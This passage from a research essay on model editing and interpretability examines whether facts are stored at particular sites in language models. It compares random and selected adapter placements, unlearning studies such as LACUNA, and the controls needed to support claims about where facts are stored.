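The finding that random sites work equally well may only partly carry over to installing facts. Making a model more truthful might require little more than pushing most answers in one direction, and many heads could do that. A list of facts requires a different output for every subject, which takes more capacity. A single-head edit in Alpaca-7B has 4,096 + 128 = 4,224 trainable parameters. At the 2.03 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for an attention adapter, it could hold about 8,600 bits, or roughly 260 ten-digit phone numbers. A list of a thousand phone numbers would fail at that site because of its size alone, and training for truthfulness would not reveal this limit.

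Smaller amounts of factual material look much like truthfulness in that they can be installed in many places. ROME can write a single fact at nearly any layer of GPT-J, and Yang and colleagues used full fine-tuning to install a long list of facts almost anywhere.

One comparison with random sites does involve knowledge. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Navigating by Old Maps*, 2026) used circuit discovery, which looks for the smallest set of components that reproduces a model's behavior on a task. They trained only the selected components of Mistral-7B, then repeated the training with the same number of random components and the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, both choices beat training the whole model, and the selected components did not do substantially better than the random ones.

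They also tried unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge or skills. The two targets were a set of biology questions and induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern.

| Target | Components trained | Target forgotten | Other knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Selected | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Induction | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
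| Induction | Selected | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Choosing the components improved both biology scores by about two points and the induction scores by less than one. The researchers think knowledge benefits more because it depends mostly on MLPs, whose role changes less during training than attention's does. Selected sites may therefore be slightly better than random ones for facts, but a two-point gain doesn't show that the facts are stored only at those sites.

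### Why a failure is also weak evidence

In the truthfulness experiment, the random heads seemed unrelated to the behavior when they were edited with fixed vectors, but trained edits to the same heads controlled it about as well as edits to any others. A failed edit can therefore be misleading, because the failure may come from the editing method rather than the site.

The learning rate can also decide the outcome. Wang and Veitch found that smaller edits needed higher rates, using 0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for 16 heads and 0.002 for a single head. An experimenter who tunes the rate on the largest adapter and reuses it everywhere could easily underestimate what small sites can do. A high rate can also mislead. One of Tan and colleagues' attention adapters, trained at a high rate, lost everything it had memorized partway through the run, so a test at the end would have missed what it had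 been able to store.

Rank matters in a similar way. Someone who tested only low-rank adapters in the small model that Iofinova and Alistarh edited might have concluded that no single block could make the change, even though a higher-rank adapter in one block could.

The training objective can matter even more. When Park and Jo used MEMIT to edit layers 4 to 7 of LLaDA, 92% of edits with one-token answers worked, but only 27% of those with four-token answers did. The problem was that MEMIT optimized each edit for a prompt with the whole answer masked, while LLaDA fills in an answer piece by piece. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the optimization, success on four-token answers rose to 73% in the same layers, so the earlier failures didn't show that these layers can't hold longer answers. The new procedure also used four times as many optimization steps, but the extra steps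 alone raised success only to 39%.

A failure to install facts at one site is more informative if the experimenter has tuned the learning rate, rank and number of steps separately for that site. It also helps to train the failing adapter on other data of about the same size. If an attention adapter can learn a thousand random strings but not a thousand phone numbers, lack of capacity can't be the reason.

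Even a well-tested failure to install facts at a site shows only that the frozen model can't use changes there. Training from scratch changes every weight together, so it could still store facts at that site, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's attention-only models.

### Facts whose location is known

Most studies have to guess where a fact is stored, but in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) decided this in advance. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them.

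The models memorized enough of these details for Boglioni and colleagues to build their tests. The researchers had picked the trainable weights at random from nearly the whole network, including both attention and MLP matrices. This is strong evidence against the idea that facts must be stored in one natural place, since a model can store a phone number in scattered weights if those are the ones that training is allowed to change. The result doesn't show where facts are stored during ordinary pretraining, which has no such restriction.

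The researchers then tried to make the models forget half of the groups. They compared several standard unlearning methods with an "oracle" that changed only the weights known to store the information. To measure how accurately each method targeted those weights, they estimated the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight would show more sign of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, with 0.5 being chance.

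SimNPO, the best of the standard methods, suppressed email addresses in the smaller model nearly as well as the oracle did. But its accuracy score was only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the oracle. So a method can keep a fact out of a model's answers while hardly singling out the weights that store it.

The difference appeared when the researchers tried to recover the facts by fine-tuning each model on questions about other people, then asking about each forgotten person 200 times. They recovered fewer email addresses after the oracle's unlearning than after SimNPO's. The two methods were equally resistant to recovery of numerical details, such as phone numbers.

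This is the best argument for knowing where a fact is stored, but the choice of weights may not explain the whole difference, because the oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO. Running the oracle's objective on an equally large random set of weights would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the objective.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, seem to have found the reverse. They also installed facts through known parts of a model, and their score identified the right part almost perfectly (0.981 on the same kind of scale). But the best place to unlearn a fact matched its storage site for only 17 of 36 facts, about as often as a coin toss would. Unlearning through a LoRA adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36.

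The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look because they define success differently. Qian and colleagues scored each model at the end of unlearning by how much it had forgotten, minus the damage to everything else. The score did not measure whether the facts could come back, so a LoRA adapter could score very well by blocking an answer that is still in the original weights.

The best place to intervene also depends on the method. Qian and colleagues selected equally large sets of MLP weights for two closely related unlearning objectives, NPO and SimNPO. The overlap they report implies that the two sets shared only about a quarter of their weights. The facts were in the same place for both objectives, so storage can't explain why the sets differed so much.

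Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) make a more positive case for localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They found that the results of unlearning and editing differed starkly depending on how they chose the components to change. They reasoned that a fact should be changed in the particular MLP layers where the model looks it up, rather than in the later components that extract the answer. If the original information is still in the residual stream, someone may find another way to get it out. An adapter that overrides "Paris" with "Rome" in the last few layers has this weakness.

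### What placement comparisons can test

Placement experiments are still informative. An adapter limits the form that a change can take, so comparing two adapters tests a hypothesis about which changes are useful. For example, ordinary LoRA starts from random directions, while a variant called PiSSA starts from the directions in which the pretrained matrix acts most strongly. With the same number of parameters, Gemma-7B scored 77.7% on GSM8K with PiSSA and 74.5% with LoRA. This result is consistent with the idea that the model's existing directions are useful to build on.

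The same result could mean only that PiSSA's starting point is easier to train from. Repeating the comparison with a different optimizer, or with other structured starting directions, would help separate the two explanations. The possible explanations for the MLP advantage need to be separated too. Comparisons at equal parameter counts support the hypothesis that a frozen transformer can learn new associations more efficiently through its MLPs than through attention. This finding is about how the model responds to changes, and it would hold even if half of the old facts were stored in attention.

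Placement results are also useful because they show what interventions do. Someone who needs to update a thousand facts wants to know which placement lets the model learn them and handle new wordings without changing other facts. They don't need to know where the old facts are. Park and Jo took this approach and chose their layers by trying all of them. The best four were layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B but layers 4 to 7 in Dream, which began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and was trained further.

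### Possible outcomes and the controls they need

Several controls would do most to strengthen a claim about storage. Testing random sites of the same size shows whether the suspected site is better than an arbitrary one. Matching parameter counts removes the advantage of a larger adapter. Training on non-factual data, such as random tokens, shows whether a site's advantage is specific to facts. Ramnauth and Scassellati raise a similar concern about editing research, which has concentrated on facts because they are convenient to test, so its patterns may not apply to other kinds of learning.

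The fourth control is a removal test, which matters most for facts learned in pretraining. The experimenter damages the weights at S, checks whether the fact disappears in every wording, and does equal damage at random sites for comparison. The experimenter then trains the model briefly on other facts to see whether the lost fact comes back. For a newly installed fact, switching off the whole adapter is uninformative because the frozen model never had the fact. Weight grafting is more useful in that case because it can test whether the changed weights are necessary or sufficient at particular token positions.

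| Outcome | What it supports | Control that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| An adapter at S installs the fact, and nobody has tried other sites | Changing S is enough, given the rest of the model | The same training at random sites of equal size |
| S works and another site fails | S is easier to train, or has more room, under those settings | Matched parameters, with separate tuning of rank, learning rate and training time |
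| S still does better after matching and tuning | S is a more efficient place to write this material | The same comparison on random tokens or a skill |
| The lead of S is clearly larger for facts than for other material | S has an advantage specific to facts | More models, new wordings and lists of different lengths |
| Random sites work as well as S | Many sites can install the fact, and S is not special | Longer lists, to find where each site runs out of room |
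| Tracing and editing both favor S | Recall passes through S, and S is a good place to intervene | A comparison for each fact instead of averages, followed by a removal test |
| Damage to S removes an old fact, and equal damage elsewhere does not | The model needs S to recall the fact, either to store it or to read it out | A check that the model can still recognize the subject and answer other questions about it |
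| The fact also stays lost after training on other facts | S probably held information that the rest of the model lacks | The same procedure on facts with a known location, as in *LACUNA* |
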